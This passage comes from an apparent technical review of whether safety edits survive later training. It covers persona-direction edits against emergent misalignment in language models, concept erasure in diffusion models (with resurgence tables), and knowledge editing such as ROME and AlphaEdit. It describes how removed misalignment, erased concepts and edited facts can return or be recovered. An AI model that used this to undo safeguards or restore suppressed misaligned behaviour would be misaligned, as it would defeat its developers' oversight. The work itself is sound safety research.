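Only one of the edits was applied to a model that was actually misaligned. Nadaf took the three published models, which had learned from bad medical, financial and sports advice, and subtracted from each LoRA update the part that wrote along the persona directions. Fine-tuning had raised the log-probability difference by about 30 nats in each model, and the subtraction lowered it by only 0.03 to 0.15 nats. The effect could hardly have been larger, because the persona component was only 0.3 per cent of the update. The edit covered at most 12 of 5,120 dimensions, which would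 by chance hold 0.23 per cent of the squared size of any unrelated matrix. The edit therefore removed little more than a random one would have, and its failure mostly shows that the persona's reading directions are a poor guide to where the training update is.

Nadaf used another edit to test whether the persona is separable from the ability to portray a bad character on request. Nadaf estimated a direction for each, removed from the persona direction whatever it shared with the other, and projected the remainder out of six writing matrices in the original, well-behaved model. If the two were separable, the preference for misaligned replies should have dropped further than the ability to play a villain. The preference dropped by 0.23 nats and the villain score by 0.46, a difference well within the noise. This is weak evidence against separability. The experiment did not test removing misalignment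 installed by training, because the model had none.

The remaining edit projected all 12 persona dimensions out of the same six matrices, again in the original model. Nadaf used it to try out a test of whether an edit removes a behaviour or only suppresses it.

All three edits took directions found in the activations and reused them, unchanged, as directions in the output of the writing matrices. Nadaf reports that these directions overlap with the misalignment direction in weight space about as little as chance would predict, though the measurement comes from an earlier version of his set-up and its raw data do not survive. His conclusion that weight edits fail "in every basis tried" is accurate, but he tried only this one basis. He never edited the eight-dimensional subspace where the updates concentrate after training.

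### Can an injection tell removal from suppression?

Nadaf injects the persona direction into the edited model's activations at increasing doses and records the smallest dose that raises the log-probability difference by 4 nats. He argues that if the edit had removed the behaviour, bringing it back should take a larger dose. The dose needed was the same before and after the edit, at 0.15 of the typical activation length. The response to each further increase was about 21 per cent steeper in the edited model. Random injections never produced the 4-nat rise.

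The problem is that the injection is added to the residual stream after the edited matrices write to it, and a projection edit does not change how later layers respond to the direction.

The two-by-two network from the start shows the problem. The edit removed the behaviour completely on the input (0,1), lowering the score from 1 to 0. Injecting (0.15, 0) between the matrix and the original readout, (1,0), raises the original score to 1.15 and the edited score to 0.15. Both scores rise by the same amount, and the test would classify this edit as suppression too.

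An unchanged onset dose thus shows that later layers still read the direction, so the model can behave badly again if further training or anything else restores it. But later layers would still read the direction even after a perfectly successful projection, so the test can't show that the edit failed. A useful check would be to apply the test to an edit that demonstrably changes behaviour, such as the refusal edit of Arditi and colleagues. If the onset dose stayed the same there too, the test would not distinguish successful edits from failed ones.

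Nadaf also extracted the persona directions again from the edited model and found about 97 per cent of them inside the subspace he had cleared. He describes the persona as having "re-formed" there, but no training took place between the edit and the second extraction. The edit covered six of the 96 matrices that write to the stream. The other 90, and the embeddings, could still write along those directions, and Nadaf acknowledges that earlier layers can supply what the edited ones no longer do. One would expect a high percentage from such incomplete coverage. The percentage also measures where the directions point, not how strong they are, so the edit may have weakened the persona without changing the percentage.

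He also tested the edited model with a prompt that excuses bad behaviour. He reports the result as above the 4-nat threshold in the main text but below it in the appendix, so the test is inconclusive.

Most importantly for durability, Nadaf did not fine-tune the edited model again. His result concerns whether an edit works when it is made, and does not show whether the weight changes or the behaviour would survive later training. His successful intervention, the projection, protected the model while it was switched on, but he did not check whether the resulting weights would resist a second round of training on bad advice without it.

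### Why projection, penalties and steering give different results

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues had already introduced projection during training in 2025, as concept ablation fine-tuning. They found candidate directions with the help of a model that was already misaligned, and people then interpreted the candidates and chose which ones to remove. Drake and Eberstadt report that this reduced misalignment roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B, again with the projection off during testing. According to Nadaf, removing the leading candidates without human selection eliminated the misalignment but also destroyed the intended skill, much as in his own experiment. He adds that Casademunt and colleagues got equally good results by adding 100 harmless examples to the training data, which makes projection most useful to developers who can't change their data.

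Chen, Arditi and colleagues had less success with a softer constraint. In their 2025 paper on persona vectors, which are directions for personality traits such as malice or flattery, they penalized movement along a trait's direction during training. According to Nadaf, the penalty failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions. Glass and colleagues suspected a similar alternative pathway in their refusal experiments. Another team's penalty on features linked to misalignment worked for one pass through the data but failed on the second.

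Chen and colleagues succeeded by adding the unwanted vector during training and removing it afterwards. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding the vector means the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. Drake and Eberstadt did the opposite, steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from its persona direction while it learned from bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2 to 49.7 per cent on average over three runs. Steering along random directions left the rate at or below its usual level.

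The sign could matter so much because the weights learn to make up the difference between the steering and what fits the data. Suppose the training data are easiest to fit when the persona component is 5, and it starts at 0. If the trainer adds 4 on every forward pass, the weights need to supply only 1, which remains when the steering stops. If the trainer subtracts 4, the weights must supply 9, and the finished model has a component of 9. Projection sets the component to zero whatever the weights supply, so fitting the data doesn't push their contribution at that layer up or down.

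This doesn't explain why projection worked where the penalty failed. Projection also leaves every other direction open, so Nadaf's model may have learned bad advice through one of them. The persona component was zero during training and came back when he switched the projection off, presumably with the value it has in a careful assistant. Its return may have overridden whatever the model had learned without it. Testing the model with the projection still on would show whether it had learned the bad advice, but none of his experiments did this. His projection was also broader than a penalty on a single direction, and that alone may explain the difference.

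### Does the contrast in timing replicate?

Drake and Eberstadt provide a partial replication. When they projected a persona direction out of Qwen2.5-32B throughout LoRA training on insecure code, misaligned answers fell from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent when they used a random direction. The model kept most of the narrow skill, producing 8.0 per cent insecure code, against 10.4 per cent in the random control. This is encouraging because they measured insecure code separately from alignment, which Nadaf couldn't do with bad advice. However, they did only one run and took the direction from models that were already misaligned.

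Drake and Eberstadt also removed a persona direction after training, from a 32B model that had learned from bad medical advice. They describe ablating the trained model's own direction, which they could only have estimated once the model was misaligned, although Nadaf's summary treats this as another case of projection during training. Misaligned answers fell from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent when they ablated the direction in one band of layers, and to 3.1 per cent when they ablated it in all layers. Some of the further drop may come from less coherent text, since incoherent answers don't count as misaligned.

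They removed about two thirds of the misalignment during training and a little over half afterwards. The data and training methods differed, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap between them is much smaller than Nadaf's, which was 100 per cent against 36.

Part of the gap Nadaf found may come from his choice of direction and layers. He used the same directions, taken from the original model, at three layers both during training and after it. He reports that Soligo and colleagues (2025) estimated a direction from a misaligned model itself and removed it at every layer, which cut misaligned answers from 17 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Removing it at one layer left 4 per cent. Arditi and colleagues proved an equivalence that should let a developer save the all-layer removal into the weights with about the same effect, at least until someone trains the model again. Edits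 made after training look much less hopeless on this evidence than on Nadaf's.

The edit would need the right direction, however. Drake and Eberstadt found that removing the persona direction from insecure code did not reduce the misalignment caused by medical advice. After correcting for the general tendency of activations to point in similar directions, they measured cosines of 0.27 between the code and medical personas and 0.12 or less between the other pairs. Nadaf found a much higher similarity of 0.90 between his three published models, though his measure used a different correction. His projection during training also prevented misalignment from financial and sports data. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which maps traits in open-weight models with persona vectors, leaves open whether such a map survives fine-tuning. A developer couldn't assume that a persona direction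 saved from one training run would work for the next.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a durability test in this literature, though it involves no edit. The researchers trained models on bad advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. At first, a few good examples seemed to correct the misalignment, and the corrected models resisted becoming misaligned again. But the good answers differed in length from the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

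## Erased concepts that return in image generators

Developers also edit image generators, usually to stop them from drawing a particular person, a copyrighted character or violent scenes. Researchers call this concept erasure. They can measure its durability fairly easily by using a classifier to count how often the concept appears in the pictures before and after further training. In a comparison of seven methods, training on 250 pictures of other celebrities brought erased celebrities back almost completely under some methods and hardly at all under one.

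### Three ways to erase a concept

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, a network called a U-Net predicts the noise in the current image, and the sampler subtracts some of it. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, which enter the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. In each of these layers, the key and value matrices convert the embeddings into features that the rest of the U-Net can use.

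Unified concept editing (UCE) rewrites these matrices with a formula and needs no training. The developer picks an anchor for each target, for example "a celebrity" for a celebrity's name, and a set of concepts to keep. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, write the objective as

||(W + Δ)C_1 - W C_*||² + ||(W + Δ)C_0 - W C_0||²

The columns of C_1, C_* and C_0 are the embeddings of the targets, the anchors and the concepts to keep. Minimising the first term makes the edited matrix treat each target like its anchor, and minimising the second leaves the other concepts alone. This is a least-squares problem, so the best Δ has an exact formula. With one target c, one anchor c_* and kept embeddings that span everything at right angles to c, it is

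Δ = W(c_* - c)c^T / ||c||²

The projection edit removes a direction from a matrix's output for every input, but UCE changes the output only for inputs that overlap with the embedding c. Other embeddings can therefore still produce the same visual features.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the model instead. A frozen copy of the original predicts the noise twice, once with the concept in the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the concept's influence on the picture. Training then teaches the model to answer the concept's prompt with

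ε(empty) - η[ε(concept) - ε(empty)]

where each ε is a prediction from the frozen copy and η sets how hard to push away from the concept. The ESD-X variant trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-U trains all the others.

Mass concept erasure (MACE) combines a formula-based edit with training. It first edits the cross-attention matrices so that the words around the target behave as if a more general term had replaced it. It then trains LoRA updates to suppress the parts of the image that attend to the concept.

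### Seven methods after harmless training

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested these three methods and four others that erase by fine-tuning: SDD, EraseDiff, SHS and SalUn. They called the return of an erased concept "concept resurgence". After each erasure, they trained the model for 1,000 steps on pictures from the same domain that did not show the erased concept. For celebrities, they used 25 pictures of each of ten other people. They trained with LoRA except after UCE, when they trained all the parameters.

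The scores below are the share of Stable Diffusion v1.4 pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept, before and after the harmless training. The objects were automobiles, ships and birds.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.000 → 0.355 | excluded |
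| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.000 → 0.367 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.000 → 0.133 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.100 → 0.267 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

The celebrity detector recognises about 99 per cent of the celebrities in the original model's images. Relative to that baseline, ESD kept about 5 per cent of its erasure effect after fine-tuning, EraseDiff 30 per cent, MACE 63 per cent and UCE more than 99 per cent.

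A high score after training counts as a return only if the erasure had worked. EraseDiff's objects are the clearest case, because the classifier almost never found them before that training and almost always found them afterwards. SalUn's objects do not count, because the classifier still found them in 83 per cent of pictures after erasure, with an error of ±0.531. SDD's erasure left more than half of the celebrities recognisable. On the unsafe content task, SDD left the model unable to draw anything, and Suriyakumar and colleagues dropped the result.

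UCE's apparent stability on unsafe content also calls for caution, because UCE had erased little such content to begin with. The researchers chose prompts labelled as producing an inappropriate image at least 70 per cent of the time, and UCE brought the rate down only to 65 per cent.

Stable Diffusion v2.1 gave similar results, though the published figures cover only ESD, SDD and UCE and omit the object task. The rate for celebrities rose from 0.291 to 0.929 after ESD and from 0.002 to 0.004 after UCE. ESD's result on unsafe content is more convincing in v2.1 than in v1.4 because the erasure initially worked better, and the rate then rose from 0.155 to 0.780. Iron Man did not return after ESD.

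Erased concepts can return quickly. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, the detector recognised them 12 per cent of the time following just 20 training steps on 250 pictures. The figure was 16 per cent after 1,000 steps on 50 pictures. Erasing more concepts at once made the return worse for ESD, with no noticeable difference for the other six methods.

The training data were more closely related to the erased concepts than the paper's summary suggests. For Iron Man, the training prompts used the same five templates as the test prompts, with other characters' names filled in. This is realistic, because someone fine-tuning a model on a set of characters would do much the same. But it may have retaught the model to draw a specific, recognisable figure when such a prompt contains a name, which is part of what the erasure had suppressed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning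 on unrelated images, such as landscapes, would bring Iron Man back.

### Erased objects under other prompts

Fine-tuning sometimes brought back an erased object when the prompt asked for something else. In one example, MACE had erased automobiles, but after harmless fine-tuning the prompt "A photo of an airplane" produced a car. Suriyakumar and colleagues counted such pictures across 2,000 prompts, including a picture only if the same prompt had not produced the erased object before fine-tuning.

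It was rare. The highest rate was 0.77 per cent, for SDD with five objects erased, and the error was larger than the rate itself. MACE reached 0.4 per cent and UCE 0.37 per cent. EraseDiff, SHS and SalUn had no cases, although models edited with these three methods drew the erased objects more than 90 per cent of the time when prompted for them directly.

I would want a control before concluding that the erased concept has returned in these pictures. An unedited model also sometimes draws the wrong object, and the count doesn't show how often it would do so after the same training. Even so, a rate of 0.4 per cent could matter to a developer whose service makes millions of pictures, especially if the erased concept is more harmful than a car.

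### Why UCE may hold better

UCE held even though its further training could change every parameter. Suriyakumar and colleagues also compared several kinds of training after it. LoRA produced no detectable return. The other results, again as the share of pictures with a recognisable erased celebrity, were tiny:

| Celebrities erased with UCE | Before training | After training cross-attention only | After training all parameters |
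|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Training only the layers that UCE had edited did no more damage to the edit than training all of them. The researchers suggest two reasons for UCE's durability. It maps the target directly to a more general concept, whereas MACE's formula changes the surrounding words and relies more on fine-tuning. UCE also edits only the cross-attention layers.

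The location of the edit can't be the whole explanation, because the main ESD runs also changed only cross-attention, and the celebrities still came back. Editing cross-attention does seem to help, though. In tests that varied which parameters ESD trained, including cross-attention reduced the return of erased concepts, and adding all the other parameters reduced it only slightly more.

The gradient update to a cross-attention matrix suggests another reason, which these experiments did not test. If a training prompt contains the embedding e, a step of size s adds -s g e^T to the matrix, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output for e. This changes the output for the erased name's embedding c by -s g (e^T c). The change is large if e and c have a large dot product and if the model draws the training concept badly, which tends to make g large.

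UCE's second term keeps the other concepts intact, so training on them may have little to correct. ESD does more damage to them. In Sun and colleagues' tests, after 100 celebrities were erased, a detector recognised other celebrities 77 per cent of the time with UCE and 24 per cent with ESD, compared with 98 per cent in the original model. Repairing that damage could bring back the erased faces too. This would also fit the finding that erased concepts returned more strongly when ESD had erased more of them. MACE doesn't fit this explanation, because it preserved other celebrities best of the three, at 92 per cent, yet its erased celebrities partly returned.

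In the same tests, UCE left the 100 celebrities it was meant to erase recognisable in 59 per cent of pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues had measured 0.1 per cent with the same detector and the same version of Stable Diffusion, but the two teams used different lists of people and may have used different settings. A developer can't assume that UCE has erased a concept without checking, and the durability results apply only if the edit worked in the first place.

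Nobody in this comparison measured the weights after the further training, so it is unclear whether the training reversed the edits or bypassed them, as it did in Glass and colleagues' language models. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, supports the view that erasure mostly breaks the link between words and pictures. With access to the weights, its testers recovered erased concepts more than 90 per cent of the time in some settings by searching for inputs other than ordinary text prompts. If the model can still generate the concept, further training only has to restore the link.

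### Is return inevitable?

Suriyakumar and colleagues also argue from theory that some return is inevitable whenever the training gradients overlap with the erased concept. Their proof uses a much simpler model, a single matrix W that predicts the noise in a vector. Mixing an image x_0 with random noise ε gives

x_t = √α x_0 + √(1 - α) ε

where α is between 0 and 1 and falls as more noise is mixed in. The model's prediction is W x_t, and training minimises the average of ||W x_t - ε||². Let P_C be the projection onto the erased subspace. Erasure means that P_C W = 0, which for a single direction is the state that the projection edit produces. The proposition states that the part of the gradient in the erased subspace satisfies

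||P_C ∇L|| ≥ 2 √(1 - α) √γ

The leakage term γ is the smallest eigenvalue of P_S P_C P_S, where P_S is the projection onto the subspace S spanned by the training gradients.

γ is zero unless the erased subspace is the entire space. The matrix P_S P_C P_S can't have a higher rank than P_C, so if P_C leaves out even one dimension, at least one eigenvalue is zero. Suppose the space has two dimensions, the erased direction is (1,0) and the gradients span the whole plane. The overlap is then as large as it can be, but P_S P_C P_S is [[1,0],[0,0]], whose smallest eigenvalue is 0, so the bound guarantees only that a length is at least zero. Counting only eigenvectors inside S wouldn't fix this, since S is the whole plane here.

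One can skip the bound and calculate the gradient exactly. Let Σ_t be the average of x_t x_t^T. Since the noise is independent of the image, the gradient is 2(W Σ_t - √(1 - α) I), and with P_C W = 0 its part in the erased subspace is

P_C ∇L = -2 √(1 - α) P_C

This expression is never zero while there is any noise, so training starts writing to the erased subspace again. The expression doesn't contain the training images, so this happens even with images that have no overlap with the erased concept. The noise has a component in every direction, and the loss rewards the model for predicting it.

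This also does not mean that the concept comes back. If α = 0.75, then √(1 - α) = 0.5. When the training images have nothing along the erased direction, the component of x_t in that direction is pure noise, equal to 0.5ε. The best top row for W is then (2,0), which predicts the noise perfectly, so the sampler removes the whole component and the concept does not appear in the picture. If the training images do vary along the direction, with a variance of 1 and no correlation with the other coordinate, the best top row is only (0.5, 0), and the model keeps most of the component.

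In the example, the weights therefore change more (2 against 0.5) when the concept is absent and the model is learning to clear the erased subspace. This undermines the paper's second bound, which rises as the variance of the training images in that subspace falls. The researchers interpret this rise as amplifying the concept's return. The bound is also meant to cover any update inside the subspace, but the proof derives it only for the step that lowers the loss most along the gradient.

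The linear model has no prompt either, so it can't represent the link between a name and a face that UCE and ESD are meant to break. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't extended the analysis to nonlinear models. Their experiments are still good evidence that erased concepts often return, though not always. Iron Man stayed erased after UCE, and the three objects became slightly rarer after MACE.

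### Hardening an erased model

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, offer a repair for models that have already been through erasure. The developer picks "retain concepts" that look like the erased one. For a golf ball, these include a ping-pong ball, a pearl and an egg. While the model draws them, the method records the inputs to each layer and finds the main directions among them, enough to cover a share γ of their total squared size. (This γ has nothing to do with the leakage term.)

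The model then trains for 100 more steps. Each gradient G becomes G - GP, where P projects onto the layer's recorded directions, so the steps don't change the layer's output for any input that lies entirely in those directions. After ESD, these steps continue ESD training. After UCE or Receler, a method that adds small trained modules to the model, the steps use the ordinary noise-prediction loss on the retain concepts.

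This mechanism does not provide the guarantee claimed in the abstract, that it "ensures that subsequent fine-tuning cannot undo the achieved erasure". The projection applies only during the 100 hardening steps, where it protects the model's output on the retain concepts, and later fine-tuning runs without it. Any durability has to come from the weights those 100 steps produce. Even a projection applied throughout training can fail, as the one on the persona gradient did in a language model.

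To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on pictures increasingly distant in meaning from the erased concept and checked the model at ten points. They counted a concept as having returned when a classifier recognised it in at least 30 per cent of the generated pictures and the score for how well pictures matched their text was close to the original model's.

| Erasure | Concept | Return without hardening | Return with hardening | Peak recognition without | Peak recognition with |
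|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-U | Van Gogh's style | checkpoint 6 | none | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| ESD-U | Golf ball | checkpoint 1 | checkpoint 4 | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| ESD-X | Van Gogh's style | none | none | 19% | 14% |
| ESD-X | Golf ball | checkpoint 4 | checkpoint 4 | 55.0% | not reported |
| UCE | Van Gogh's style | none | none | 24% | 14% |
| UCE | Golf ball | never erased | never erased | 95% | 95% |
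| Receler | Van Gogh's style | none | none | 0% | 0% |
| Receler | Golf ball | none | none | 20% | 25% |

The improvement for Van Gogh after ESD-U is large, but "none" overstates it, because recognition still rose from about 5 per cent after the erasure to 28.6 per cent, just under the threshold. These are also the best results from several values of γ. For Van Gogh, values of 0.5 and 0.7 prevented a return by this measure, while 0.3 and 0.9 only delayed it to checkpoint 8. For the golf ball, the recommended default of 0.7 delayed the return to checkpoint 3, one checkpoint earlier than with the best value.

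Hardening did not help keep the golf ball erased after ESD-X, whatever the value of γ or the choice of retain concepts. Aladawi and colleagues think that ESD-X leaves the model's representation of the object's appearance intact, so later training only has to reconnect it to the word. After UCE, the model still drew golf balls in 80 per cent of pictures before any fine-tuning, so there was little erasure for hardening to preserve.

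It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the projection, because hardening after ESD amounts to 100 more steps of erasure, and the comparison lacks a model that had the same steps without the projection. The choice of directions did affect the result. The golf ball returned at checkpoint 4 when the retain concepts looked like it, but at checkpoint 2 when they were other sports balls, which share its category but look less like it. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) describes a related problem with existing erasure methods in general. They treat concepts as separable, and this fails when the concepts activate overlapping regions of the network.

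### Other attempts at lasting erasure

Aladawi and colleagues describe Meta-Unlearning, published in 2025, as a method that simulates fine-tuning during erasure and prepares the model so that relearning the erased concept would also damage harmless related concepts. Added to ESD-U, it kept the golf ball from returning, with a peak of 22.5 per cent, but Van Gogh's style returned at checkpoint 7, with a peak of 35.2 per cent. It took about two hours, compared with six minutes for the projection method. The researchers conclude that Meta-Unlearning suits objects and projection suits styles, but with only one object and one style as evidence, that is a hypothesis at best. Fine-tuning by honest users might also trigger the damage to related concepts.

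*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta-Unlearning among a small group of methods meant to withstand adversarial prompts or later fine-tuning, which are separate goals. Sun and colleagues' method replaces W with QW, where Q is a rotation that turns the outputs for erased concepts away from their old directions. It cut recognition of 100 erased celebrities to 3.4 per cent, and a version with extra adversarial editing did well against adversarial prompts, but their main experiments don't include later fine-tuning. Unlike the projection edit, the rotation loses no information, because applying its inverse restores W exactly.

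Another approach puts the erasure in a part of the model that later training is unlikely to change. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) edits the text encoder and leaves the U-Net unchanged. The edited encoder also worked with models that others had customised with LoRA, and with Flux, a newer image generator. This could suit a developer who controls which encoder a service runs, but anyone who has the files can swap the original encoder back in. Using an edited encoder with a customised model is also an easier test of the erasure than training the encoder itself after the edit.

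## Corrected facts that fade after fine-tuning

Developers can also edit a language model one fact at a time, for example to replace an outdated answer or remove someone's personal details. This method, called knowledge editing, makes a small computed change to a few layers so that the model answers a factual question differently. Later training often removes the new answer, even when the training data are unrelated to it or the edited layers are frozen.

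### How an edit writes a fact

The most common editing methods treat an MLP's output matrix W as a lookup table. When the model processes "Windows Mobile 6.5", the activation k that enters W at the end of the name acts as a key. The product Wk is the value that later layers turn into an answer about the developer.

ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses gradient descent to find a value v that would make the model give the new answer. It then adds to one matrix

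Δ = (v - Wk)(C⁻¹k)^T / (k^T C⁻¹k)

where C is the average of kk^T over ordinary text. Multiplying Δ by k gives v - Wk, so the edited matrix returns v for this key. The factor C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Without it, the formula has the same form as UCE's edit to image generators.

MEMIT solves a similar least-squares problem for thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It balances storing the new facts against disturbing existing knowledge, whereas AlphaEdit prioritizes preserving existing knowledge. AlphaEdit takes the keys of the facts to preserve, K_0, builds a projection P onto the directions orthogonal to them, and adds ΔP to the weights instead of the original change Δ. Since PK_0 = 0, the edited matrix returns the same values as before for those keys. In practice this holds only approximately, because AlphaEdit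 treats directions that the keys barely use as unused.

### Edit success before and after training

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) wrote 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts into GPT2-XL, GPT-J-6B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained the models on 170,000 mostly multiple-choice commonsense questions. They used full-parameter training, LoRA and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

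The facts came from two datasets. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model rates the new, false answer as more probable than the true one. On zsRE, the model has to produce the new answer itself, which is harder. These are the success rates, in per cent, for 1,000 edits:

| Dataset | Model | Method | Unedited | Edited | Then LoRA | Then DoRA | Then full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
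| CounterFact | GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 20.0 | 93.4 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 92.6 |
| CounterFact | GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 20.0 | 100.0 | 89.3 | 90.6 | 21.9 |
| CounterFact | GPT-J | MEMIT | 15.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| CounterFact | GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 15.0 | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.0 |
| CounterFact | Llama-2 | MEMIT | 11.4 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 47.6 |
| CounterFact | Llama-2 | AlphaEdit | 11.4 | 99.1 | 52.4 | 56.9 | 48.6 |
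| zsRE | GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 32.8 | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| zsRE | GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 32.8 | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| zsRE | GPT-J | MEMIT | 23.5 | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| zsRE | GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 23.5 | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| zsRE | Llama-2 | MEMIT | 45.6 | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| zsRE | Llama-2 | AlphaEdit | 45.6 | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

Individual scores in the results table may be unreliable, because several sets are identical to two decimal places across runs that should differ. It is still clear that some edits survived almost intact and others nearly disappeared. Larger batches of edits also did worse. After LoRA fine-tuning, MEMIT edits to GPT-J had a success rate on zsRE of 89 per cent for 100 edits and 67 per cent for 10,000.

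LoRA fine-tuning cut AlphaEdit's success in Llama-2 on zsRE from 93.2 to 50.5 per cent. An unedited Llama-2 scored 46.9 per cent after the same training, so only about 7 per cent of the edit's original gain was left. Without that comparison, the loss would look like only about half the edits. MEMIT's edits to Llama-2 on the same dataset had barely worked even before fine-tuning.

### Is LoRA gentler on edits?

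Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning removes markedly more edits than LoRA or DoRA. Across three models, it lowered edit success by 38 per cent on average, compared with 29 per cent for LoRA and 30 per cent for DoRA. That difference comes from Llama-2, where full fine-tuning lowered edit success by an average of 74 per cent. In GPT-J, full fine-tuning removed less than 5 per cent of edits, while LoRA and DoRA each removed around 20 per cent.

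Edits to GPT-J may have survived full fine-tuning partly because the model learned less from it. After full fine-tuning, an unedited GPT-J averaged only 37 per cent on the commonsense tasks, compared with 64 per cent with LoRA and 68 per cent with DoRA.

In Llama-2, by contrast, full training seems to have damaged factual knowledge in general. Choosing at random between two answers should give a score of about 50 per cent on CounterFact, and the edited Llama-2 scored 48 or 49 after training. In the unedited model, the neighbourhood score, which measures whether related but unedited facts remain correct, fell from 91 to 50 per cent. Cheng and colleagues consider such general forgetting an unlikely cause because the trained models did well on the commonsense tasks. But the models had just been trained on those tasks, so good results there can't rule out that they forgot other things.

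Fine-tuning with LoRA gives the cleaner evidence that edits are fragile. It nearly halved the edit success of the AlphaEdit version of Llama-2, but lowered that version's neighbourhood score only from 84 to 81 per cent and left the unedited model's at 91 per cent. LoRA did not change the edited weights, so removing its update would restore the edits, unless someone had merged the update into those weights.

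Fading can help when someone has planted a false fact in a model, but a developer can't rely on ordinary fine-tuning to remove such facts from a model from an unknown source. GPT-J kept nearly all its CounterFact edits after fine-tuning.

### Why AlphaEdit's edits decayed more

The gap between the methods is largest in Llama-2, where AlphaEdit lost 47 points on CounterFact after LoRA and MEMIT lost 6. Cheng and colleagues report the same pattern in the other models, but the figures for those models are more mixed. On CounterFact after LoRA, GPT2-XL kept more of its AlphaEdit edits than its MEMIT edits, and GPT-J didn't lose much of either.

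They suggest that AlphaEdit puts its changes in directions that fine-tuning does not prioritise, where the changes are liable to shrink or rotate. This explanation is incomplete, because an edit should be safe in a direction that training does not change. As with UCE's matrices, a plain gradient step on an input with key e changes the matrix by a multiple of ge^T. If e is among the keys that AlphaEdit protects, this step is orthogonal to the edit (their entry-by-entry product sums to zero), so it reverses none of the edit.

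A more likely weakness, which the experiments did not test, is that AlphaEdit depends on a small part of the key. Suppose the key is (1, 0.1), other facts use only the first coordinate, and the edit has to add 1 to the output. Without restrictions, the smallest weight change that does this is the row (0.99, 0.10). AlphaEdit can't change the weight on the first coordinate, so it needs (0, 10). If training in an earlier layer then shifts the key to (1, 0.05), the unrestricted edit still adds about 1, but AlphaEdit's adds only 0.5. MEMIT should fall in between, because it discourages changes along heavily used directions without forbidding them.

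### Edited facts against learned facts

Fine-tuning can damage any knowledge, so edited facts need to be compared with facts that the model learned in the ordinary way. Wen and Zhang (2025) made that comparison in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using 50 facts to edit and 100 that the model already knew. They tested three editing methods: ROME, direct fine-tuning of a single layer, and MALMEN, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. They ran each method until every edit had succeeded.

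After instruction training, Llama-3-8B still gave 37 per cent of the new answers introduced by ROME, 63 per cent of those from direct fine-tuning and 82 per cent of those from MALMEN. It retained between 82 and 83 per cent of the pre-trained facts in all three cases. MALMEN's edits were still less durable than the pre-trained facts, because they fell from 100 per cent during instruction training, while the pre-trained facts had already dropped to about 80 per cent during editing and then held steady.

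The model's confidence in a fact did not predict how well it would survive fine-tuning. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's new answers faded faster than pre-trained facts, even though their probabilities were above 99 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for the pre-trained facts. Wen and Zhang suggest that pre-trained facts last because they appeared in many wordings during training and are stored across many layers, whereas an edit usually uses one wording and changes only a few layers.

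They also removed training texts that shared content words with the prompts or the true answers, but the new answers still faded. An edit can therefore fail even without the kind of contrary examples that Glass and colleagues blamed for the return of refusal.

How well edits survived also depended on the later task. Wen and Zhang fine-tuned edited copies of GPT-2 XL on web text, film-review classification, instructions, or short factual statements in the same format as the edits. ROME's edits survived the first three tasks less well than those of the other two methods, but survived the factual statements better. They think ROME ties the new fact to that sentence format, though they did not test this directly. The amount of training differed between tasks, but all the methods had the same stopping rule within each task, so the change in their ranking is still informative. A developer who tests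 an edit after one kind of fine-tuning therefore can't assume it will survive another.

### Where the answers go

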